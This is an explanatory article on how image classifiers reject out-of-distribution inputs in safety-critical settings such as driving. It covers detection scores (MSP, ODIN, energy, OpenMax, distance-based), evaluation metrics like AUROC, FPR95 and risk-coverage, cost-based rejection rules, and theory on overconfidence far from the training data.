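# Overfitting and the rejection of out-of-distribution inputs by image classifiers in safety-critical uses

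## How an image classifier handles inputs it was not trained for

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm goes through a set of labelled pictures many times, making small changes to the weights so that the network's output moves closer to the labels. Each full pass through the pictures is called an epoch, and the weights saved at one moment of training are called a checkpoint.

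An image classifier can only answer with one of the classes its designers chose before training. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the usual closed-set assumption that test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Pictures from a road camera may not meet this assumption. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, give the example of a driving system that labels an animal absent from its training data as a traffic sign. Where such a mistake could hurt someone, engineers often add a detector that rejects pictures unlike the training data. The detector usually relies on values computed inside the classifier, so changing the classifier's training can also change which pictures the detector rejects.

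### From logits to probabilities

For every picture the last layer of the network computes one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, and a higher one means more evidence for that class. The softmax function then converts the logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Because of the division, the $K$ probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows.

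Suppose a classifier for three traffic signs (stop, yield, speed limit) receives a photograph of a deer, and the logits are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which sum to 9.41, so the probabilities are 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. The system reports a stop sign with 79% confidence. Because the classifier has no class for "none of these", the probabilities of the three signs must sum to 100%. Even if all three logits were zero, each sign would get a probability of one third.

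Suppose a clean photograph of a stop sign yields logits of 9.0, 7.5 and 6.0. (These numbers are invented, and real images would not line up so neatly.) Each exponential is about 1,100 times larger than for the deer, but so is the sum, so the probabilities are the same. Softmax keeps the differences between the logits but discards their overall level, which may be what distinguishes a sign from a deer.

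### New classes and new conditions

An inlier is an input from the distribution that supplied the training pictures, and an outlier is an input from outside it. Papers usually call these "in-distribution" (ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally separates two kinds of outlier. In a covariate shift, the pictures change but the relation between picture and label stays the same, as when the training dogs sat on grass and the test dog wears a raincoat against a dark background. In a semantic shift, a new class appears, such as a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. On the road, a known sign in fog is a covariate shift, and an animal shown to a sign classifier is a semantic shift.

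Good behaviour differs between the two. Any label the classifier gives the fox is wrong, so rejection is the only acceptable outcome. The foggy stop sign does have a correct label, so a detector that rejects the picture helps if the classifier mislabels it but discards a correct answer otherwise. Most published experiments avoid this complication by testing only on new classes.

New classes can be similar to the old ones or very different from them. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) note that an unknown species of shark may look so much like the known sharks that their detector fails to reject it. Test protocols also differ in how similar the unknowns are to the training classes. Salehi and colleagues explain that researchers in open-set recognition hold back some classes of one image set to use as the unknowns, while those in out-of-distribution detection usually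 take the outliers from a different image set.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector computes a score for each picture and rejects the picture when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold typically comes from inliers alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set it when a higher score means a more foreign picture. The scores of $n$ reference inliers are sorted in ascending order, and the threshold is the value in position $n(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable share of falsely rejected inliers. With 10,000 reference pictures and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th value.

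With this method, engineers don't have to guess in advance what foreign objects will appear. But it fixes only the share of valid images that the system wrongly rejects, and only if new valid images score like the reference images. Engineers have to find out by experiment how many outliers get through.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed rejecting a picture if its MSP is low, as a baseline for other methods. In their tests, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%, but in about 90% of random pairs of a digit and a noise picture, the digit had the higher MSP. Detection depends only on this ordering, so a badly inflated probability can still be a usable score. MSP is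 useless, however, for the deer and the stop sign above.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which changes the calculation in two ways without changing the trained network. First, it divides all logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. They tried values up to 1,000. At such temperatures, the top probability depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. Second, ODIN shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to affect inliers more than outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of inliers, one network trained on small photographs accepted 34.7% of a set of outliers under MSP and 4.3% under ODIN. A second network, tested on the same pictures, showed a smaller improvement, from 38.9% to 23.4%.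 Liang, Li and Srikant tuned the temperature and the pixel shift on 1,000 pictures from each outlier set, which a deployed system would not have, although they report that the choice of tuning set hardly mattered. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to the temperature, which brings the score closer to the raw logits.

The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits directly. At a temperature of one it is

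$$E = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}$$

and the detector rejects pictures with high energy. The deer above has an energy of −2.24 and the stop sign −9.24, so the level that softmax discards is back. Liu and colleagues show a real pair with the same pattern: an inlier and an outlier with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 have energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Over six outlier sets, again with 95% of inliers accepted, the average share of accepted outliers fell from 51% with MSP to 33% with energy. The advantage is less clear away from that one threshold. AUROC, the probability that a random outlier looks more foreign to the detector than a random inlier, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% on average and went down on two of the six sets.

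Bendale and Boult's OpenMax adds a "none of these" class to a trained classifier. For each class, it averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training pictures and measures how far each picture's vector lies from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in their experiments). For a new picture, OpenMax uses the fitted curves to convert the distance from each top-scoring class's average into a probability that the picture does not belong to that class. It lowers the logits accordingly, moves the removed amount to an extra "unknown" class and applies softmax again. It rejects the picture if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low. On 80,000 test pictures, 30,000 of which came from unseen classes or were synthetic images built to fool a network,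 OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more pictures than softmax with its best threshold.

Other scores measure distance between features, the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each picture's feature vector to length one and measure the distance from the new picture to its $k$-th nearest training picture, with $k=50$ in one of their main experiments. The older Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture lies from the centre of each class. It assumes that the features of a class form a Gaussian cloud, which a statistical test on their network rejected. When the scores were set to accept 95% of inliers, the nearest-neighbour score let through 29% of outliers on average and the Mahalanobis distance 38%. When the outliers were pictures of house numbers, however, the Mahalanobis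 distance let through only 9%, compared with 28% for the nearest-neighbour score.

Such reversals are common. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detection methods on 56 networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently, and no method was best in every case. A finding about how training affects MSP may therefore not hold for energy-based or distance-based methods.

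### Overfitting and its neighbours

Overfitting means that further fitting of the training data makes performance on new inliers worse. That definition leaves open how to measure performance, and two common measures can disagree. Accuracy counts how often the right class comes out on top. The loss, which training minimises, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true class, so it punishes confident mistakes severely. Here is an invented log for a classifier with two classes and 100 test pictures:

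| Epoch | Training error | Test accuracy | True-class probability, pictures it gets right | True-class probability, pictures it gets wrong | Test loss | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 75.5% |
| 60 | 1% | 76% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 93.8% |
| 200 | 0% | 80% | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 99.7% |

The network classifies ten more test pictures correctly at the end than at the start, but its test loss nearly doubles because it is now very confident in its 20 remaining mistakes. It overfits after epoch 20 if we measure by test loss, but never if we measure by test accuracy, and it gets four more pictures right as training error falls from 1% to zero.

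In real networks, the loss on held-out images can rise while the error on them falls. Soudry and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, trained a network on ten classes of small photographs for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and the end, the training error fell from 4% to 0% and the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the held-out error fell, with some fluctuation, from 12.4% to 8.9%. They prove why this happens for a linear classifier whose training data a straight boundary can separate. Once the classifier gets every training example right, larger weights still slightly reduce the training loss, so the weights keep growing, and so does the loss on any held-out example on the wrong side of the boundary. Meanwhile, the boundary may still be improving, which would lower the error. The proof is only suggestive for deep networks, but Guo, Pleiss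 and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, saw the same divergence in a 110-layer network, where test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose.

A classifier is overconfident when its predicted probability is higher than its chance of being right. If it gives 100 pictures a confidence of 80%, about 80 of the answers should be correct. The last row of the log shows 99.7% confidence but 80% accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that overconfidence tends to grow with the size of the network and with weaker regularisation (the constraints that keep the weights small in training), but they did not claim a causal link.

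In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) measures memorisation of a training example by how much more likely a network is to predict the example's label when trained with the example than without it. If the network gives a picture its label 95% of the time when that picture is in the training set and 20% of the time when it is not, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggests counting an example as memorised if its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5. Networks can memorise huge numbers of examples. Feldman cites an experiment in which one reached over 90% training accuracy on more than a million photographs with random labels. A network trained on random labels is useless for classifying new pictures.

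When the labels are real, memorising training images can improve accuracy on new ones, so zero training error does not prove overfitting. Image classes contain many rare varieties, such as a bird species seen from an odd angle, and some appear only once in the training set. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish a lone example of a variety that will recur from an anomaly that will not. Feldman proves that, when rare varieties together make up enough of the data, the algorithm must fit the anomalies too to get close to the lowest possible error. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) later identified memorised training images that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images.

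Unlike these notions, detection overfitting involves outliers. It is a decline in outlier detection as training continues, even while accuracy on new inliers holds steady or rises. Cheng and colleagues report a stretch of training in which the training error nears zero and the test error is still falling, but AUROC falls too. An engineer who watches only test accuracy would see improvement and miss the decline in outlier detection.

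### The image sets that recur

Most experiments use a handful of public image sets, and the same set can supply inliers in one study and outliers in the next.

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of pictures at the same size, divided into 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.
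- ImageNet, in its usual 2012 version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
- Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet; researchers often crop or shrink its pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and use them as outliers for CIFAR networks.

The choice of out-of-distribution dataset has a large effect on the result. Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to pull pictures of the same class together in feature space, then used their nearest-neighbour score to decide which inputs to accept. With the threshold set to accept 95% of inliers, the network accepted 2.4% of SVHN pictures and 38.8% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

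## The trade-off between rejecting valid inputs and accepting foreign ones

A detector can mistakenly reject an inlier, which loses an answer that was probably right, or accept an outlier, which the classifier then labels as one of its known classes. The false rejection rate is the share of inliers that the detector rejects, and the outlier acceptance rate is the share of outliers that it accepts. In practice, some inliers nearly always look more foreign than some outliers, so no threshold brings both rates to zero. A stricter threshold rejects more outliers but also more inliers.

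In a hypothetical example, a detector is attached to a classifier that labels 95.2% of inliers correctly. The test set has 10,000 inliers and 10,000 outliers, and every accepted outlier counts as an error. Coverage is the share of all 20,000 images that the detector accepts.

| Threshold | Inliers accepted (correctly labelled) | Outliers accepted | False rejection rate | Outlier acceptance rate | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted pictures |
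|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 (9,520) | 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 47.6% |
| Lenient | 9,500 (9,180) | 1,600 | 5% | 16% | 55.5% | 82.7% |
| Medium | 9,250 (9,000) | 750 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Strict | 8,700 (8,540) | 500 | 13% | 5% | 46.0% | 92.8% |
| Very strict | 8,000 (7,900) | 300 | 20% | 3% | 41.5% | 95.2% |

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all thresholds at once. It can plot the share of accepted inliers on the vertical axis against the outlier acceptance rate on the horizontal axis. The very strict threshold is then the point (3%, 80%), and the lenient one is (16%, 95%). A detector that scores pictures at random produces the diagonal, and a perfect one produces a curve through the top left corner.

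AUROC is the area under this curve, and it measures how often a random outlier looks more foreign than a random inlier. Suppose the threshold starts so strict that the detector accepts nothing, and then gradually loosens. Each time the detector accepts an outlier, the curve moves one step to the right. Its height at that step is the share of inliers already accepted, which are exactly the inliers that look less foreign than that outlier. The area is the average of this share over all the outliers.

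For the invented detector, joining the points with straight lines gives an AUROC of 95.0%. But about 86% of that area lies to the right of the lenient threshold, where the detector accepts more than 16% of outliers. A safety engineer would probably never run it there. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ a lot at the thresholds an engineer would use, which is why most papers also report an error rate at one fixed threshold.

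### Two error rates called FPR95

The usual metric for this trade-off is FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which group the researchers call positive.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) counts a rejected outlier as a true positive. Its FPR95 is a false rejection rate, the share of inliers that the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of outliers. For the invented detector, this is 13%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) treats inliers as the positives. Its FPR95 is an outlier acceptance rate, the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers. For the same invented detector, this is 16%. The comparisons of ODIN, energy and nearest-neighbour scores described earlier also fixed the share of accepted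 inliers.

Papers still differ on whether they treat inliers or outliers as positives. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) uses inliers in its definition of AUROC, while its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses outliers. The switch leaves AUROC unchanged, because swapping the groups only flips the ROC curve about a diagonal. It does change FPR95, so readers comparing FPR95 across papers have to check which definition each paper uses.

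The two versions also differ in how useful they are for deployment. An engineer needs only valid pictures to set the threshold that keeps 95% of inliers. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of outliers requires outliers, and the result holds only for similar ones. A false rejection rate from Henriksson and colleagues therefore describes how well two sets of scores separate, but an engineer may not have been able to choose the threshold behind it in advance.

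### Coverage and risk

Neither version of FPR95 measures whether the classifier labels the accepted inliers correctly. A risk-coverage curve accounts for this by plotting coverage against risk, the error rate among the accepted pictures, for every threshold. At the very strict threshold, the invented detector accepts 8,000 inliers and 300 outliers out of 20,000 pictures, for a coverage of 41.5%. Of those 8,300 pictures, 7,900 get the right label, so the accuracy is 95.2% and the risk is 4.8%, but the detector has a false rejection rate of 20%.

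With such a curve, engineers can start from a requirement and read off the threshold. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) applies this idea to networks that classify every pixel of a road scene. As an illustration, it requires a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%, and looks for a threshold that meets both. If one exists, the study treats the new image set as in-distribution for that network, even when the pictures come from another country or camera. The best threshold gives the greatest coverage at the accepted risk.

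In work on classifiers that can abstain but never receive outliers, "coverage" has a different meaning, the share of inliers that the classifier accepts, as Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) point out in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. By that definition, the very strict threshold has a coverage of 80% instead of 41.5%.

Henriksson and colleagues compute coverage over inliers and outliers together and summarize the curve with two numbers. The first, CBPL ("coverage break-point at performance level"), is the coverage at which accuracy on accepted pictures returns to the classifier's original accuracy on inliers alone. The invented classifier started at 95.2% and regains that accuracy at the very strict threshold, so its CBPL is 41.5%. The second number, Cov10, is the coverage at an error rate of 10%. The invented detector reaches 90% accuracy at the medium threshold,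 so its Cov10 is 50%.

CBPL can penalize accurate classifiers. A classifier that started at 97% accuracy has to return to 97%, which may require a very strict threshold, while one that started at 85% has an easier target. CBPL can therefore fall as accuracy rises during training, even if the detector separates the two groups as well as before. Henriksson and colleagues included Cov10 because it sets the same target for every network.

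CBPL and Cov10 both have an upper limit when the two groups are equally large. The invented classifier can give at most 9,520 correct answers. If 95.2% of the accepted pictures must be correct, the detector can accept at most 10,000, so CBPL cannot exceed 50%. By the same reasoning, Cov10 cannot exceed 52.9% here, or 55.6% for a classifier that makes no errors on inliers. Henriksson and colleagues used 10,000 pictures in each group, yet they report CBPL values up to 52.9% and a Cov10 of 56.96%. They take coverage above 50% as a sign that the detector also removed inliers the classifier would have got wrong, but that cannot be the explanation because removing pictures lowers coverage. Their calculation must depart from the stated definitions somewhere, so their coverage figures are weaker evidence than their false rejection rates.

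### When outliers are rare

Test sets often contain about as many outliers as inliers, whereas a road camera may deliver thousands of ordinary pictures for each foreign one. This ratio greatly affects the practical consequences, but it doesn't change the ROC curve or either version of FPR95, because each rate is calculated within a single group.

Henriksson and colleagues report false rejection rates of 55.75% and 10.37% for one CIFAR-10 network with the ODIN detector, on Tiny ImageNet and SVHN outliers respectively. Both rates apply when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Now suppose that 10,000 pictures arrive and 100 of them are outliers:

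| | False rejection rate of 55.75% | False rejection rate of 10.37% |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers caught | 95 | 95 |
| Inliers rejected | 5,519 | 1,027 |
| Inliers rejected per outlier caught | 58 | 11 |
| Share of rejections that are outliers | 1.7% | 8.5% |

Even the better detector rejects about eleven valid pictures for every outlier, and each rejection could make the car slow down or hand control to the driver. The worse detector seems acceptable when inliers and outliers are equally common, because 63% of the pictures it rejects are then outliers. Its AUROC of 87.4% on the Tiny ImageNet outliers doesn't show that catching 95 rare outliers would mean rejecting more than half of the valid pictures.

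The chance of accepting at least one outlier depends on the number of pictures as well as the proportion of outliers. In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) argues that keeping the average risk low is not enough, because a single accepted outlier can destroy trust in a system, and proposes assessing the expected maximum risk within a limited number of samples. If one picture in 10,000 is an outlier and the detector accepts 5% of outliers, each picture has a chance of 5 in a million of being an accepted outlier. The chance of at least one such failure is 4.9% over 10,000 independent pictures and 99.3% over a million, although the average risk per picture is the same. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the failures in a real car would come in clusters.

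Vasiliuk also finds that errors on inliers often account for most of the total risk on common image benchmarks. For example, if the invented detector is set to its strict threshold and 100 of 10,000 pictures are outliers, the system accepts 5 outliers and about 158 inliers that the classifier gets wrong. Improving the classifier would then reduce the total risk more than improving the detector, unless a mistake on an outlier is much more harmful than one on an inlier. His analysis identifies when outlier detection is essential and when it is redundant.

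### How costs determine the threshold

Choosing a threshold requires deciding how many valid pictures it is worth rejecting to catch one outlier. This example assigns a penalty of 1 to each needless rejection and 100 to each accepted outlier, and leaves out mislabelled inliers for now. With 100 outliers among 10,000 pictures, the medium threshold of the invented detector rejects about 742 inliers and accepts 7.5 outliers on average, for a total penalty of roughly 1,490. The total is about 1,790 at the strict threshold and 2,095 at the lenient one. Moving from medium to strict rejects 218 more inliers for each additional outlier stopped, which is more than the 100 that these penalties justify.

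If only one picture in 10,000 is an outlier, having no detector gives the lowest total penalty. Accepting everything incurs 100 penalty units, while even the lenient threshold incurs about 516, nearly all for rejected inliers. With equal numbers of inliers and outliers, the very strict threshold gives the lowest total penalty of the five. The detector and the penalty for each type of error are the same in all three cases.

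In 1970, Chow derived the optimal rejection rule for the case without outliers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a wrong label is ten times as bad as a rejection, the classifier should abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. If its probabilities are accurate, this means rejecting every image whose maximum softmax probability is below 90%.

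Chow's rule fails when a network is overconfident. In the invented training log of the previous section, the final network was wrong on 20 of 100 test pictures and gave each wrong answer a probability of 99%. With a 90% threshold, the rule would accept all 20. An engineer could still choose a higher threshold by experiment if right answers score higher than wrong ones.

Franc and colleagues extend Chow's rule to a mixture of inliers and outliers. Let $\pi$ be the share of outliers in the stream, and let $p_I(x)$ and $p_O(x)$ be the probability densities of picture $x$ among inliers and among outliers. Let $r(x)$ be the expected cost of the classifier's answer if $x$ is an inlier. Rejecting an inlier costs $\varepsilon_1$, accepting an outlier $\varepsilon_2$ and rejecting an outlier $\varepsilon_3$. Accepting the picture is worthwhile if

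$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x)+\pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2 \;\le\; (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1+\pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3 .$$

The left side weighs the costs of accepting and the right side those of rejecting. Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ and rearranging gives the optimal rule:

$$r(x)+(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} \;\le\; \varepsilon_1 .$$

When there are no outliers, $\pi$ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Otherwise, the score includes a second term that measures how typical the picture is of outliers compared with inliers. This term grows with the outlier rate.

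Suppose the loss is 10 for a wrong label on an inlier, 100 for an accepted outlier, 1 for a rejected inlier and 0 for a rejected outlier. A picture has a 2% chance of a wrong label if it is an inlier, so $r(x)=0.02\times 10=0.2$. The system should reject it when the ratio $p_O/p_I$ exceeds about 0.8 if 1% of pictures are outliers, or about 80 if only one in 10,000 is.

Engineers may struggle to rate the harm of a mislabelled sign against that of an unnecessary stop, so Franc and colleagues offer two versions that don't need such ratings. In the first, engineers set a minimum share of inliers to accept and a maximum share of outliers, then look for the detector with the lowest error rate on the accepted inliers. This version does not need the outlier rate. The second replaces the limit on outliers with a minimum precision, the share of accepted pictures that are inliers, which depends on the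 outlier rate. At the very strict threshold above, precision is 96.4% if half of the pictures are outliers and 99.96% if 1% are. All versions lead to the same kind of score, a weighted sum of $r(x)$ and the ratio $p_O(x)/p_I(x)$.

Ordinary detectors compute one score, which may combine these two quantities badly. Franc and colleagues show on synthetic data that the usual metrics can then disagree about which detector is better. One detector has a higher AUROC than another (88% against 76%) but a lower OSCR (82% against 86%), a related measure that credits an accepted inlier only if its label is correct. When a detector must accept at least 70% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers, the first misclassifies 15.7% of the inliers it accepts, and the second cannot meet the limits. A detector that combines two scores misclassifies 13.3%.

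In one experiment in *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa used ImageNet pictures as inliers and a difficult set of other classes as outliers. They set each detector to accept 90% of inliers, then averaged the share of accepted inliers that were mislabelled and the share of outliers that were accepted. This average was 45.3% with the softmax estimate of $r(x)$ alone, 15.1% with an estimate of the ratio alone and 13.9% with the best weighted sum of the two. Their method learns the ratio from an unlabelled mixture of inliers and outliers, such as recorded inputs from a system in use. They also prove that no algorithm that learns from inliers alone can guarantee a near-optimal detector for every possible kind of outlier.

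The outlier rate in the field is hard to measure. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) proposes to estimate how often shifted inputs occur from the outputs of detectors, and to combine the result with the probability that the network is correct in each condition. Even a simple version of such an estimate can be sensitive to small errors in the assumed rejection rates. A detector that rejects 13% of inliers and 95% of outliers will reject 13.82% of a stream in which 1% of pictures are outliers. Working backwards from 13.82% with those rejection rates gives the correct outlier rate. But if the detector really rejects 14% of inliers, perhaps because the weather has changed, using that rate with the same 13.82% gives an outlier rate slightly below zero.

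### Tuning on the test outliers

If an engineer picks a threshold by looking at the test outliers, it will usually do well on them but may do far worse on the other outliers that appear in deployment. The engineer may also use the test outliers to tune the score's settings, such as ODIN's temperature and pixel shift, or to choose among checkpoints of the same network. If AUROC fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, choosing the one that does best on the test outliers partly selects for luck.

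Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, designed a procedure called OD-test that measures the effect of this kind of tuning. It takes inliers from one image set, outliers for choosing the threshold and any other settings from a second, and different outliers for the final test from a third. The procedure rotates through all compatible combinations of sets, 308 for each detection method.

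Shafaei and colleagues trained a network directly to separate the first set from the second. It did so almost perfectly, but its average accuracy on the third set was only 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The network had learned what distinguished one particular set of outliers, and much of that knowledge was useless for another set. A detector with a single adjustable threshold is far less able to overfit in this way, so its accuracy should drop less on new outliers. But even ODIN, the best method on the larger and more varied images, stayed below 80% on average. The tests used equal numbers of inliers and outliers and gave both errors the same weight, so whoever builds an application must account for how rare outliers are and how serious each error is.

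Newer benchmarks keep tuning and testing apart, though less strictly than OD-test. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for using the test pictures to choose settings. For CIFAR-10, they reserve 1,000 inliers and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from 20 classes for tuning and choosing the checkpoint. None of these 20 classes appears in the test outliers, but the other Tiny ImageNet classes do, so the tuning outliers share a source and a style with one of the test sets. Their ImageNet benchmark has a similar overlap of source. Tests on the remaining outlier sets are closer to the conditions of OD-test.

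An outlier set can also contain pictures that aren't outliers. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that some classes occur in both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so their count of accepted outliers includes pictures that the classifier may have labelled correctly. The overlap inflates their false rejection rates, because the detector must be very strict to reject 95% of a set that includes valid objects. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures from Tiny ImageNet for this reason.

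The definition of an inlier matters just as much. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues also counted blurred, restyled and otherwise altered pictures of known classes as inliers. With a standard ImageNet network and the maximum softmax probability, AUROC on outliers that resemble the inliers fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detector often treated altered pictures of known classes as new classes. Some of those rejections may have been useful, because the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%.

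The most demanding recent test set comes from ImageNet itself. Rozumnyi and colleagues began with 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Human annotators confirmed 655 as outliers, found a valid ImageNet class in 962 and could not decide on 980. The researchers then tested eight classifiers with 21 detection methods each, set to accept 95% of inliers. Even the best method for each classifier accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the 655 outliers.

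## What theory predicts about fitting the training data and rejecting outliers

Theory does not settle whether fitting the training data more closely helps or hurts outlier detection. One argument implies that more accurate classifiers should reject outliers better, but in a simple mathematical model, more accurate classifiers accept more of them. Both predictions depend on how a classifier treats images unlike those it trained on, and training on inliers alone puts few limits on that.

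### Should better classifiers reject better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, argue that a classifier that is better at telling the known classes apart should also be better at noticing new ones. They offer the argument as an explanation for a strong correlation that they had measured between the two abilities. It goes roughly like this:

1. The usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a classifier gets the lowest expected loss by giving the true probabilities. With infinite data, the classifier that minimises this loss is therefore perfectly calibrated, neither overconfident nor underconfident.
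2. Real training sets are finite, but a classifier with a lower test error is probably closer to that ideal, and so better calibrated.
3. If low confidence is the sign of a new class, a detector based on confidence should work better with the more accurate classifier.

A classifier minimizes its expected log loss by giving each class its true probability. For example, suppose that 80% of blurred pictures of a certain kind show a stop sign and the rest show a yield sign. If the classifier gives "stop" a probability of $p$, its expected loss is $-0.8\log p-0.2\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.8$.

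Vaze and colleagues acknowledge that the second step is an assumption. It failed for Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, whose test loss rose while its test error fell.

The third step has the biggest gap. The expected loss is an average over inliers, so a classifier can give any probabilities to a picture that never occurs among them and still minimize the loss. Two classifiers could agree on every inlier, and so have the same accuracy, loss and calibration on inliers, while on outliers one spreads its probability evenly over the classes and the other puts 100% on a single class. A detector that uses MSP would separate inliers from outliers almost perfectly with the first classifier, but would rank nearly every inlier-outlier pair in the wrong order with the second.

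Some outliers look just like inliers. For these, the optimum determines the classifier's output, but that output doesn't help reject them. If nearly every red octagon in the training distribution is a stop sign, a well-calibrated classifier should be nearly certain that a red octagonal advertisement is also a stop sign.

The argument needs a further premise about how confidence on outliers changes as the classifier improves. A perfectly calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so improving from 80% to 95% accuracy raises its average confidence on inliers by 15 percentage points. This helps the detector if confidence on outliers rises by much less. That could well happen, for instance if the classifier learns to detect details that new classes lack, but it would depend on the properties of neural networks and image classes and doesn't follow from the scoring rule. The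 correlation of 0.95 that Vaze and colleagues found on small benchmarks is evidence for their conclusion, but it doesn't establish the missing premise.

### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident in one class as the input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction. This large family of networks uses the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

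The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on, and passes its input through, or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is one linear function, and its logits are $f(x)=Vx+a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. There are finitely many combinations of on and off, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries and is linear in each. Convolutions, pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks don't change this.

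Now take a picture $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ lie on a straight line out from the origin. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves it can never come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k,$$

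where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. This is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $\langle v_k,x\rangle$. If no two rows of $V$ are identical, then for almost every direction one class has the steepest slope, and its lead over all the others grows without limit. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability that approaches 100%. With two classes whose slopes differ by 0.2 and whose offsets are equal, the winning probability is 88% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=50$.

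Hein and colleagues consider the condition about identical rows very weak for a normally trained network. They also point out that ODIN's temperature does not help, because dividing the logits by a constant only makes the lead grow more slowly. The energy score, by contrast, depends on the level of the logits. If the steepest slope is positive, the energy falls without limit and the detector accepts the input, but if all the slopes are negative, the energy rises and the detector rejects it.

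Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each unit responds most strongly at one training example, and its response fades with distance. Hein and colleagues also prove that, far from all the examples, every logit goes to zero and all classes get nearly the same probability. The theorem also doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

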